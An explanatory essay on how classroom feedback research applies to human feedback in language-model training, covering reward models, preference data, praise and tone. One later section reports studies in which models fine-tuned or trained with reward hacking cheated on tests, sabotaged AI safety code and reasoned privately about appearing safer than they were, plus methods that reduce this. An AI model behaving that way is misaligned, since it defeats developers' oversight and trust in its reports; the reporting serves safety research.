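# What research on classroom feedback implies for designing human feedback in model training

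## Feedback to a student and feedback to a model

Feedback is information a learner receives about how well they did a task, which may change how they do it next time. Teachers give it when they mark an exercise, and psychologists and education researchers have studied its effects for about a century. Developers of artificial intelligence began using it much later. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns language by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. Its developers then have people judge its answers and use those judgements to adjust the program so that it is more likely to produce the kind of answers people preferred.

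A teacher judges a student's work, and a rater compares, scores or comments on a model's outputs for use in training. A teacher can write a paragraph about one wrong answer, but a rater usually just picks the better of two responses. Whether the classroom findings can help design the rater's job depends on how the feedback then changes the student and the model.

A twelve-year-old or a language model might answer £48 when asked for the original price of a shirt that costs £40 after a 20% discount. The right answer is £50, because 20% of £50 is £10, which leaves £40. The solver probably worked out 20% of the sale price, £8, and added it back on. Taking 20% off £48 would have exposed the mistake, since that leaves £38.40.

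### What counts as feedback in a classroom

A teacher who sees the answer £48 in an exercise book can respond in several ways. "Wrong" is verification feedback, which tells the student only whether the answer is right. "The answer is £50" is correct-answer feedback, which gives the solution without explaining it. "The shop took 20% off the original price, so £40 is 80% of what you want" is elaborated feedback, which adds an explanation, a hint or a worked example. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of more than a hundred publications, arranges messages like these loosely by complexity, starting from no feedback.

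Researchers disagree about what counts as feedback. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) defines it broadly as information from some agent about a person's performance or understanding. The agent can be a teacher, a classmate, a parent, a book, or the student, who looks up the answer and finds that £48 is wrong. In this account, feedback always follows an attempt, and it becomes more like teaching as the message gets longer. Shute uses purpose to define a narrower category, "formative" feedback, which is information meant to change a learner's thinking or behaviour so that learning improves. She does not apply the term to feedback that does harm.

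In 1983, the management scholar Ramaprasad proposed a stricter definition, under which information about the gap between actual and desired performance becomes feedback only when someone uses it to alter the gap. *A Review of Feedback Models and Theories* (Lipnevich and Panadero, 2021) traces much of the later educational thinking to that definition. If the teacher writes a careful note about percentages and the student never opens the book, the note is feedback under Hattie and Timperley's definition but not under Ramaprasad's.

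Hattie and Timperley's framework has had the widest influence of all these. Lipnevich and Panadero asked 38 colleagues which feedback models they knew, gathered 67 candidates and cut them to 14. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports that Hattie and Timperley's was by far the most cited of the 14, with over 14,000 citations at the time, and the only one every consulted expert had named.

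Hattie and Timperley see the purpose of feedback as closing the gap between where a student is and where the student should be. To do that, it must answer three questions: "Where am I going?" (the goal), "How am I going?" (progress towards it) and "Where to next?" (what to do now). They call the answers feed up, feed back and feed forward. A teacher who writes only "wrong" beside £48 has answered "How am I going?" but left the student to guess at "Where to next?".

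If the goal is vague, students cannot see the gap between it and their current work, and comments on their progress have no clear standard to refer to. Hattie and Timperley give the example of a class asked to create mood in a story, where the teacher comments on spelling, presentation and length. Students can also close the gap without learning, by abandoning the goal, lowering it, or combining it with so many others that they can always point to one they have met.

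The same framework sorts feedback by what it is about, and distinguishes four levels. Each could produce a comment on the shirt:

- **Task:** "£48 is not the original price."
- **Process:** "Before you calculate, work out which price the shop took the 20% from."
- **Self-regulation:** "You know how to take off a discount. Try it on your own answer and see whether you get £40."
- **Self:** "You're a clever girl."

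Task-level feedback is about the work itself. Process feedback is about the method behind the work, so it can also help with similar problems. Self-regulation feedback prompts students to monitor their own work, in this example by running the check that the answer of £48 fails. Self-level feedback is about the person, and the comment above could be made about any answer to any question. Hattie and Timperley argue that process and self-regulation comments help deep understanding most and self-level comments help least. They argue that task-level comments help when students can use them to improve their strategies. Some feedback makes performance worse.

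### From reinforcement to information

Early researchers had a simpler picture. Lipnevich and Panadero trace the field to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. According to his Law of Effect, a response becomes more likely when a satisfying result follows it. B. F. Skinner's behaviourism extended the idea with schedules of reinforcement and punishment. In a classroom, roughly, the problem about the shirt is a stimulus and £48 is a response. The teacher's "wrong" is a mild punishment that makes £48 less likely next time, and a "right" after £50 would have made £50 more likely.

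Kulhavy and Stock criticised this view in 1989, and Lipnevich and Panadero set out their reasons. The sequence of task, answer and verdict only superficially resembles stimulus, response and reinforcer. A laboratory animal meets the same stimulus repeatedly under tight control, whereas a student meets a different problem each time and gives a different answer, so there is hardly a fixed response to strengthen. Behaviourists also advised teachers to keep errors few, but did not describe how a student gets from a wrong idea to a right one.

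Their replacement treats feedback as information and has three stages. First, the student compares the problem with what she already knows and gives an answer, with some degree of confidence. She then compares the teacher's message with that same knowledge. Later she meets the problem again, and the message may or may not have changed what she knows. Her confidence is central to the account, because being told "wrong" puts a student who guessed £48 in a different position from one who was certain of it.

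In 1977, Raymond Kulhavy showed that feedback, in Hattie and Timperley's words, "can be accepted, modified, or rejected". The student may conclude that the answer key has a misprint, or she may accept that £48 is wrong but decide, mistakenly, that she should have subtracted the £8. Kulhavy's break with behaviourism was only partial, though. Lipnevich and Panadero count his paper among those still heavily influenced by it, and his definition of feedback covered only procedures for telling a learner whether a response was right or wrong.

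*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* summarises a 2023 study in which Mandouit and Hattie argue that students use feedback only if they hear it, understand it, can act on it, and think the likely gain is worth the effort and emotional risk.

This history is directly relevant to language models because the most common way to train them on human judgements belongs to a branch of computing called reinforcement learning. As the name suggests, much of what follows resembles Thorndike's view of feedback more than Kulhavy's.

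### How a rater's choice changes a model

Preference-based training means training a model on human choices between responses. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps: making a model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the first model against the reward model.

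The first step is necessary because a model trained only to predict the next word does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives one such model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about Florida politics, gambling law and plant breeders' rights, as a scraped web page might. Developers fix this by training the model further on examples of questions followed by good answers. The result is called a policy, the technical term for a model under training viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Given the shirt problem, the policy might answer £50 in 60% of cases, £48 in 30% and something else in the rest.

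The developers sample two responses to the same prompt. For example, response A might reach £50 and response B £48, each with a few lines of working. A rater reads both and picks A, which adds an entry to the training data containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The rater may have noticed exactly where B went wrong, but a plain comparison has no place to record it.

These choices are also less reliable than they look in a data file. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes them as judgements that people make under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often under time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A hurried rater could easily prefer a fluent answer of £48 to a terse answer of £50.

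**A reward model turns choices into scores.** Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and raters cannot supply one for each of the enormous quantity of responses that training will generate. So the developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra component that outputs a single score. They fit it to the raters' choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, then

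P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the sigmoid gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that a rater would choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95.

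Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the choices in the data. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, a number that is small when the prediction was good:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The push on the score difference equals the probability the reward model gave to the response the rater rejected, so it is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. A surprising choice therefore moves the scores more than an expected one. This is logistic regression with the difference in scores as its input.

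The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change the result, so 101.2 and 100.2 give 0.73, just as 1.2 and 0.2 do. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not mean "correct". If the policy had produced £48 and £32 (the result of taking another 20% off the sale price), the rater would still have had to pick one, and the reward model would have learned to score it higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

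Giving each response a single score also forces the responses into one ranking. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this as a reason some researchers have replaced the single score with methods from game theory.

**The policy changes.** Raters take no part in this step. The policy generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four responses to the shirt problem score 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. The average is 0.4, so the first two become more likely, even if the second is a persuasive response that gives £48 as the answer.

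Left alone, the procedure would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the version they started with, called the reference policy. In outline the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how heavily that distance counts.

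Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, uses the same kind of preference data without training a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

By classroom standards, a comparison between two responses gives little information. It carries at most one bit, the same as "right" or "wrong", and does not show whether the chosen answer is right. Borges and colleagues (2023) add in *Let Me Teach You* that it also leaves out how much better the winner was and whether the loser was better in some respect. It gives no guidance on how to improve either response. Of Hattie and Timperley's three questions, it gives a partial answer to one, "How am I going?". The method works because many thousands of comparisons together can reveal regularities that no single one does.

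The shirt problem also overstates the need for human raters, since a few lines of code can check whether an answer equals £50. Developers now often use such checks as the reward for tasks of this kind. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of modern training, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning with these verifiable rewards. Human preferences matter most where no program can mark the answer, as with tone, helpfulness or the quality of an essay.

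### Changing the weights or adding to the prompt

All of this changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Feedback can also reach a model through its prompt, the text from which it produces its next response, without changing the weights. Suppose a user reads the answer £48 and types, "The shop took 20% off the original price, not off £40. Try again." The comment becomes part of the prompt, and the model's next answer may well be £50.

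A change to the weights affects every later conversation, but preference-based training first reduces the judgement to a choice or a score. A comment in the prompt keeps all its detail and can take effect at once. However, if another user raises the same problem in a new conversation, the model won't have the comment and will be as likely to answer £48 as it was before.

One message can help a student both correct her current work and learn for later. She reads the teacher's note, corrects the shirt problem and may still remember the point next week. When a model corrects its answer after a comment, that is evidence only that it can use the comment while the comment is present. Developers can make the correction last, for instance by training the model to give the same answer without the comment, but this takes a further round of training.

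Kulhavy's objection to reinforcement applies differently to the weight route and the prompt route. On the weight route, nothing corresponds to a student rejecting a verdict. If the rater mistakenly preferred £48, the update favours £48. The KL penalty restrains good and bad updates alike because it measures distance, not whether the rater was right. On the prompt route, the outcome is open in something like Kulhavy's sense, since the revised response may follow the comment, follow half of it, or repeat £48 with a new justification.

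### FELT, a map from one field to the other

Borges and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to apply educational theory to language models. They objected that researchers who gave models written feedback had relied on intuition about what makes a comment useful. They surveyed the main educational models, largely those that Lipnevich and Panadero had collected, and built a framework called FELT (feedback, errors, learner and task), which they revised in 2024.

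The task component covers how hard the problem is, whether it has a definite answer, and how the prompt presents it, including how much freedom the prompt leaves the model to disregard a comment. The learner is the model, and its size and training data correspond to a student's prior knowledge. The learner component also covers how feedback acts on the model, including whether it changes the weights or only appears in the prompt.

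Errors vary in type and severity. A wrong guess needs only the right information. Adding 20% of the sale price is a systematic error, which will recur in every discount problem and needs more insistent correction. Finally, the feedback component has a content, a timing and a source. Source has an unusual meaning for a model, as the 2024 version notes. A student knows whether a comment comes from her teacher or a classmate, but a model has this information only if the prompt includes it.

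The revised framework divides feedback content into four types. All four apply to the shirt problem, and three match Hattie and Timperley's questions fairly well.

| Content type | What it conveys | A comment on £48 | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner status | What the learner got right or wrong | "£48 is wrong; you took 20% of the sale price." | How am I going? |
| Goal | The target, as a correct answer or an example solution | "The answer is £50." | Where am I going? |
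| Procedural | What to do on the next attempt | "Divide the sale price by 0.8." | Where to next? |
| Peripheral | Background on the task or its concepts | "A discount is a percentage of the original price." | None |

Ten further dimensions describe how a comment delivers its content. They include the level of detail at which it addresses the answer, how much of the answer it covers, whether its tone is positive or negative, and how much of it is new to the learner. Comments of the same type can therefore take many forms. For example, "check your percentages" and "divide £40 by 0.8" are both procedural.

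FELT leaves out some of the educational theory on the grounds that it does not currently apply to language models. The framework has no direct place for a learner's emotions, mixed motives (such as wanting to look competent as well as to succeed), sense of control over the task, or willingness to hear criticism. It also omits processing at the self level. These omissions are sensible, but they remove much of what educational researchers use to explain why feedback fails. For example, FELT has no equivalent of Mandouit and Hattie's student, who weighs the emotional risk of reading a comment. It can still describe the wording that would trouble her, because tone is one of its ten dimensions and a prompt can contain praise or scorn whether or not the model can be pleased or hurt by it.

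The 2023 version included one small trial as evidence. Borges and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write plain-language summaries for 50 media articles about research papers. They gave it one of two kinds of feedback through the prompt, either a reference summary or a description of what a good summary should do, and had it revise. Both kinds raised the average score, but the description raised it more. With the description, GPT-4 also filled its revisions with words like "groundbreaking", apparently because the description included grabbing the reader as a goal.

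The trial supports little more than the claim that different comments produce different revisions. One of the researchers did all the scoring. The trial also had no control group of summaries revised without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from a second attempt. Neither kind of comment responded to what GPT-4 had written, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of the more effective kind from that of better initial instructions.

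The 2024 version drops the trial and presents FELT as a purely theoretical framework whose ten dimensions still need testing on models. The paper suggests that any component that fails such a test may reflect a difference between language models and human learners.

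## Feedback about the task and feedback about the self

Psychologists were slow to accept that feedback can do harm. Thorndike noticed in 1913 that school grades can impede learning. In 1950 Sidney Pressey described a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. The device usually improved learning but sometimes reduced it, including when students were learning Russian vocabulary. As Kluger and DeNisi recount in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), an influential review of 1956 repeated Pressey's favourable conclusion and ignored the exceptions. In 1988 another group of researchers called the benefit of feedback "one of the most accepted principles in psychology".

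### How often feedback makes things worse

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) was the first large count of how often feedback fails. This meta-analysis pooled results from many separate studies, giving 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not, with 23,663 observations. It expressed each comparison as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The mean d was 0.41, which places the average person with feedback above roughly 66% of those without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people given feedback did worse, and sampling error could not explain this.

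Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, ran a similar meta-analysis for education alone, with 994 effects from 435 studies and about 61,000 participants. The average effect was initially 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. Several of these values came from an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning, which listed an effect of 11.98 for one small study. Wisniewski and his co-authors could not work out how that figure had been calculated. Hattie had earlier put the average at 0.79 by averaging existing meta-analyses, a method that can count the same study several times.

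The two figures for harm, a third and 17%, need not conflict. Kluger and DeNisi included studies from workplaces and laboratories, while the later team included only studies in educational settings. The later team also accepted studies that tested the same students before and after feedback, without a control group. Students usually improve between two tests whatever the teacher does, so such studies will seldom find a negative effect. Their average effect size was 0.63, compared with 0.42 for studies with a control group.

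**Heterogeneity.** Even if the average effect of 0.48 were correct, it would be a poor guide to any particular comment, because it combines different treatments whose effects vary widely. Meta-analysts measure disagreement between studies with I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce. In Wisniewski and colleagues' data it was 86%, and 83% after they removed the extremes. If the effects roughly followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and 17% of its area below zero, the standard deviation would be nearly 0.6, so results of zero and 1.1 would both be unremarkable. The real distribution has more extreme values than a bell curve.

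Publication bias pushes published averages up, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. The bias is clearest in small studies, whose results vary widely. If only the favourable ones are published, a plot of effect size against study size looks lopsided. Wisniewski and colleagues found this asymmetry among journal articles but not among dissertations, which students generally have to submit whatever they find. The average effect was 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations. Dissertations may differ in other ways, and they supplied only 116 effects, but 0.36 is probably closer to what a teacher should expect. If unfavourable results go unpublished, 17% is also an underestimate of how often feedback does harm.

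Other averages are similar or lower. Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, found 0.41 for 116 interventions that delivered feedback digitally. The education researcher Thomas Guskey, writing in Phi Delta Kappan in 2019, cites a 2011 meta-analysis of formative assessment with an average of 0.25 and individual results from −1.0 to +1.5. Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of Feedback* that some participants at a 2025 symposium of 50 feedback researchers warned against treating the meta-analyses as conclusive, because many of the underlying studies may be too small. The average is positive in all these syntheses, but some individual results are negative, so teachers and designers of training data need to know which comments have negative effects.

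### Feedback Intervention Theory

Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback about failure and feedback about success had about the same average effect on performance. This ruled out their first explanation for the harm, which was that praise encourages people and criticism discourages them. Their alternative, Feedback Intervention Theory, explains the harm by where feedback directs a person's attention.

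1. People regulate what they do by comparing feedback with a goal or standard. A gap between the two moves them to act.
2. They hold many goals at once, and the goals form a hierarchy. At the bottom are the details of carrying out a task, such as which price to take 20% of. In the middle is the motivation to do the task well. At the top are goals about the self, such as being a capable person or looking like one.
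3. Attention is limited, and only the gaps that receive attention affect behaviour. Attention normally rests around the middle of the hierarchy.
4. Feedback moves attention up or down, and so changes which gap the person tries to close.

The student who answered £48 to the problem about the discounted shirt could get feedback at different levels. "The shop took 20% off the original price" directs her attention down to the detail she got wrong. "Seven out of ten, and your target was nine" keeps it on the task as a whole. "You came bottom of the class" moves it to the top level, where the gap is between the person she wants to be and the person the teacher has just described. She can't close that gap by dividing £40 by 0.8, but she might close it by deciding that maths is not for her.

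According to the theory, attention to the self hurts a student's performance in two ways. Thoughts about herself use up mental resources that the problem needs, and they produce emotions that can interfere with her work. Pleasant thoughts can do this too, so the theory predicts that praise will make feedback less effective even though students like it. It also predicts that the harm will be greatest on hard tasks, which need all of her mental resources. On an easy task, some self-consciousness may even help, just as an audience helps people do things they have mastered. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback worked better on familiar and simple tasks, and they note the irony that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from it.

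The 1996 data allow a test, because the studies differed in whether their feedback contained cues to the self. Hattie and Timperley's review reproduces the main comparisons:

| Feature of the feedback | Average d with the feature (effects) | Average d without it (effects) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
| Wording meant to discourage | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |
| High threat to self-esteem, against low | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
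| Cues to the correct solution | 0.43 (114) | 0.25 (197) |

Praise and discouragement are both associated with weak or negative effects, despite their opposite tones, while cues to the correct solution are associated with stronger positive effects. This is consistent with the idea that feedback works better when it draws attention to the task, as cues do, than when it draws attention to the person, as praise and discouragement may.

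This is still weaker evidence than an experiment. The studies with praise differed from those without it in tasks, participants and much else, so something the table does not show may explain the effect attributed to praise. A researcher also had to judge how threatening each kind of feedback was. And the theory is about attention, which the table does not measure, so the shift towards the self is inferred from the wording of the feedback.

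Feedback can also be threatening without any threatening words. Daumiller and Meyer (2026), in *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, describe feedback as something learners interpret, with the setting shaping how they interpret it. Students anxious about maths may disengage after a plain correction, and a helpful note can feel like exposure in a class where mistakes are shameful. So whether a comment is about the task or the self depends partly on the reader.

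Kluger and DeNisi advise practitioners to pair feedback with a clear goal set beforehand, so that recipients can focus on the goal instead of themselves. They add that anyone who introduces feedback should test whether it works.

### Comments, grades, and both together

An experiment in Israeli schools comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback about the self. In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler (1988) randomly assigned each of twelve classes of fifth- and sixth-graders, aged about eleven or twelve, to one of three kinds of feedback. She analysed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter.

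The pupils did two tasks that a pilot study had shown they enjoyed. In one, they built words from a set of letters. In the other, they came up with as many unusual ideas as possible, such as uses for an object. Two days later they got their work back with feedback and did similar tasks, expecting more feedback of the same kind. Three hours later they received that feedback and did a final set of tasks, knowing that nobody would evaluate their work.

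The comments group got one sentence, which named something the pupil had done adequately and something to improve. For example, it might say that the pupil had quite a few correct words but could perhaps think of more long ones. The grades group got a number from 40 to 99, and the experimenters told them it showed how they had done relative to classmates. The last group got both a number and a sentence.

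| Feedback | School achievement | Word task, first session → last | Ideas task, first session → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | High | 18.8 → 24.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| Comments | Low | 10.1 → 13.5 | 10.3 → 14.3 |
| Grades | High | 19.6 → 16.5 | 19.7 → 14.9 |
| Grades | Low | 9.9 → 8.6 | 10.3 → 8.5 |
| Both | High | 19.6 → 11.8 | 18.7 → 15.0 |
| Both | Low | 9.6 → 5.8 | 10.1 → 9.2 |

Only the pupils who received comments without grades improved. They also stayed interested, rating the final tasks at about 6.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for those who got only grades and 4.9 for those who got both.

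The last two rows matter most for the theory. The pupils who received both a comment and a grade did no better than those who received only a grade, and they did worse on the word task. They had all the information in the comments, so that information alone does not seem to explain why comments without grades worked better. The grade seems to have stopped pupils from using the comment. Of the pupils who received only a comment, 95% could later recall at least part of it, compared with 45% of those who also received a grade. Most of the pupils who received both remembered the grade.

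The pupils' later work fits this too. In the comments group, most pupils improved in the way they were advised to, whether that meant finding more long words or more short ones. In the combined group, the advice barely predicted how pupils improved. Of those advised to write more long words, 35% did so, but 25% of those advised to write more short words also wrote more long ones.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Butler assigned whole classes to conditions but analysed the results as if she had assigned each pupil separately. With four classes per condition, one unusually keen or disruptive class could have affected the results. The work lasted only three days. High achievers mostly received high grades and low achievers low ones, so the effect of being graded is hard to separate from the effect on pupils of learning that they had done well or badly. The grades also ranked pupils against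 each other, which makes them about as close to feedback about the self as a number can be. A mark for meeting a fixed standard might have done less harm.

Guskey makes that last point, but also says the damage was confined to the bottom quarter of each class. That is true of interest while pupils still expected a grade, but the table shows that by the final session the damage had reached the top quarter too. High achievers may work for a grade while one is on offer and lose interest once it no longer is.

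Adding a comment to a grade can help. Guskey describes Ellis Page's 1958 study, in which 74 secondary school teachers marked a test as usual and then, at random, added nothing, a stock phrase such as "Let's raise this grade!" or a comment of their own. On the next test, students who had received stock phrases scored higher than those who had received only a grade, and students who had received personal comments scored higher still. Page's students were getting real grades from their own teachers and would have received them anyway, whereas Butler's were working for strangers on puzzles they liked and had no reason to think about rank until someone ranked them.

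Across primary and secondary schools, students who receive grades have lower achievement and motivation than students who receive comments. Compared with no feedback, grades raise achievement somewhat but lower motivation. Butler's experiment could not test this because it had no group without feedback. Removing feedback does not reliably protect motivation, either. Ohio State University describes a study by the educational psychologist Alison Koenka in which students who received grades with written comments on a high-stakes test gained more motivation than students who received no feedback. Butler's finding that comments work better than grades has held up reasonably well, but it does not support a general ban on grades.

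### Praise for ability and praise for effort

The best-known experiments on praise suggest that whether it helps depends on what is praised. Mueller and Dweck (1998), in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, gave fifth-graders a set of moderately difficult visual puzzles and told them all they had done very well. They then told some children "You must be smart at these problems" and others "You must have worked hard at these problems", while a control group heard nothing more. Next, the experimenters gave the children a much harder set, told them all they had done badly, and finally gave them a set as difficult as the first.

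Before the hard set, the children chose what kind of problem to work on. In the first of the six studies, 67% of those praised for intelligence preferred problems that would let them look good over problems they would learn from, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. After the failure, the children praised for intelligence enjoyed the puzzles less and solved fewer on the final set than they had at the start, while those praised for effort solved more. Mueller and Dweck argue that a child who accepts success as proof of being clever has to accept failure as proof of the opposite. This would explain how a compliment can lower performance. Feedback Intervention Theory would instead attribute the drop to distraction.

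Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Li and Bates (2017), in *Does Mindset Affect Children's Ability, School Achievement, or Response to Challenge?*, tested 624 children aged ten to twelve across three studies. Praise for intelligence did not harm the children's performance, and their beliefs about whether ability can change were unrelated to their school grades. The original result is therefore doubtful. It may depend on details of the procedure or on the children, or the original studies may have overstated it.

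The wider evidence on praise is also mixed. Meyer and colleagues report that praise can strengthen motivation when it recognises something students control, such as effort or strategy, or when it signals progress. It can reduce engagement when it implies that they have already reached the goal. This can happen without harming a student's self-image, because a student who believes she has finished has no reason to continue. Criticism lowers intrinsic motivation less when it includes details of how to improve, and when it compares the work with a fixed standard instead of with other people. The advice to keep comments on the task therefore rests on several kinds of evidence and would still have support without Mueller and Dweck's result.

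### What could correspond in a model

The discussion so far assumes a learner who cares about the feedback. Feedback Intervention Theory applies to a learner with goals about the self, limited attention, and emotions that interfere with work. We can ask whether feedback that goes beyond the task affects a language model differently without assuming the model has any of these. Two questions that can be answered by observation replace the one about self-esteem.

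The distinction between feedback about the task and feedback about the self has two possible parallels in language models. The first is in training, which changes the model's weights. Praising someone's ability turns a judgment of one piece of work into a judgment of the person. Similarly, rewarding a model for one behaviour might change how it acts in general, though it might change only that behaviour. The second is in the prompt, where praise or an insult is just more text, but might change the accuracy of the answer that follows.

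The word "attention" means something different for language models than it does for students. Most language models contain a mechanism of that name, which sets how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one. Irrelevant text can reduce the weight given to relevant text, and Shi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that a stray sentence in a maths problem lowers accuracy, even if it only mentions somebody's age. If an insult lowered a model's score, researchers would therefore need to compare it with a neutral remark of the same length before attributing the drop to feedback about the self.

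### How the framing of a rewarded behaviour changes its spread

Narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

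In a control that bears directly on framing, they kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad change disappeared. With the new requests, the code was what a helpful programmer would write, rather than a malicious one.

Two groups turned this into a deliberate technique in October 2025 and called it inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting Traits from LLMs during Training Can Suppress Them at Test-Time*, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English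 once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, the model didn't learn to use Spanish as a general habit.

Tan and colleagues propose that this works because the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising to the model. Imitation training, like the fitting of a reward model, makes larger changes for surprising examples. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives the one it should copy with probability p, training pushes it toward that answer with strength 1 − p. Suppose a model would write flawed code 5% of the time after an ordinary request and 90% of the time when asked to. The push is 0.95 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so with the instruction present, training changes the model much less and less can spill over. Wichers and colleagues, who reported the technique independently in the same month, found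 that the instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training best prevented the model from acquiring it, which is consistent with this explanation.

The largest test used reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a program can exit early with the code that signals success, so that the tests appear to have passed. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks where the tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's own model training.

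At about the point when the model learned to cheat on its tasks, its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Half of its responses to a simple question about its goals included private reasoning about appearing safer than it was. Ordinary preference-based training afterwards fixed its behaviour in chat but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

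Then they changed one line of the training prompt to present the cheating as acceptable. One version said that hacking the tests would help the researchers understand their training tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Surprise explains this result less easily than the Spanish one, because the reward drove cheating almost to its maximum with or without the line. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the result to association. In the text from which a model first learns language, people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so rewarding cheating also strengthens those other behaviors, while cheating with permission has different associations.

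A follow-up extends the same idea to cases where developers have not noticed which behaviour they are rewarding by mistake. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (December 2025), Azarbal and colleagues had models produce answers under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained them on those answers as though the prompt had permitted it. The models were less likely to learn to flatter, lie to users or write code only to pass faulty tests, even though the reward still favoured these behaviours.

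The evidence that framing controls how far a fault spreads is strong, because the experiments vary the surrounding words while holding the rewarded answers or the reward constant. But inoculation did not fix the fault on the task itself, since MacDiarmid and colleagues' model kept cheating. And if a model has learned to do something when permitted, a user who grants permission may well bring the behavior back.

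### Praise and insults in the prompt

Tests of tone have produced small and contradictory results. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, gave each one five alternative openings from very polite to very rude, and ran every version through GPT-4o ten times. Accuracy rose from 80.8% with the very polite opening to 84.8% with the very rude one. But that difference is only two questions out of 50, and repeating the same questions shows how consistently the model answers them, not whether the difference would hold on others.

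Cai and colleagues (December 2025) found the reverse in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* They compared very friendly, neutral and very rude prompts on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models tended to do slightly worse with rude prompts, but the difference was statistically significant only in some humanities tasks, and it mostly disappeared when they combined questions across subjects.

An experiment by Meincke and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, may explain why small studies disagree. They asked two OpenAI models 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each, beginning with either "Please" or "I order you". The wording changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but in both directions, and the changes cancelled out over the whole set. In a set of 50 questions, a few that happen to shift the same way can look like a general effect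 of politeness. In a later report, the same group found that threats and offers of money also made no consistent difference to average accuracy.

Developers have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, or sensitive in other ways. The experiments also differ from the classroom studies in a basic way, because the tone came with a new question, before the model had attempted anything. Butler's pupils received a judgement on work they had already done, together with advice on how to improve it. The closest equivalent would be to show a model its own answer of £48 and the correction "The shop took 20% off the original price", then add praise, an insult, a class rank or an equally long remark about the weather, and compare the revisions.

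### Whether the cause is the same

The tone of a prompt has almost no average effect, so there is little reason to look for a common cause. The large swings on single questions do not resemble injured pride, since they happen with "please" as well as with an order. They are what one would expect if many small differences in wording can change an uncertain answer.

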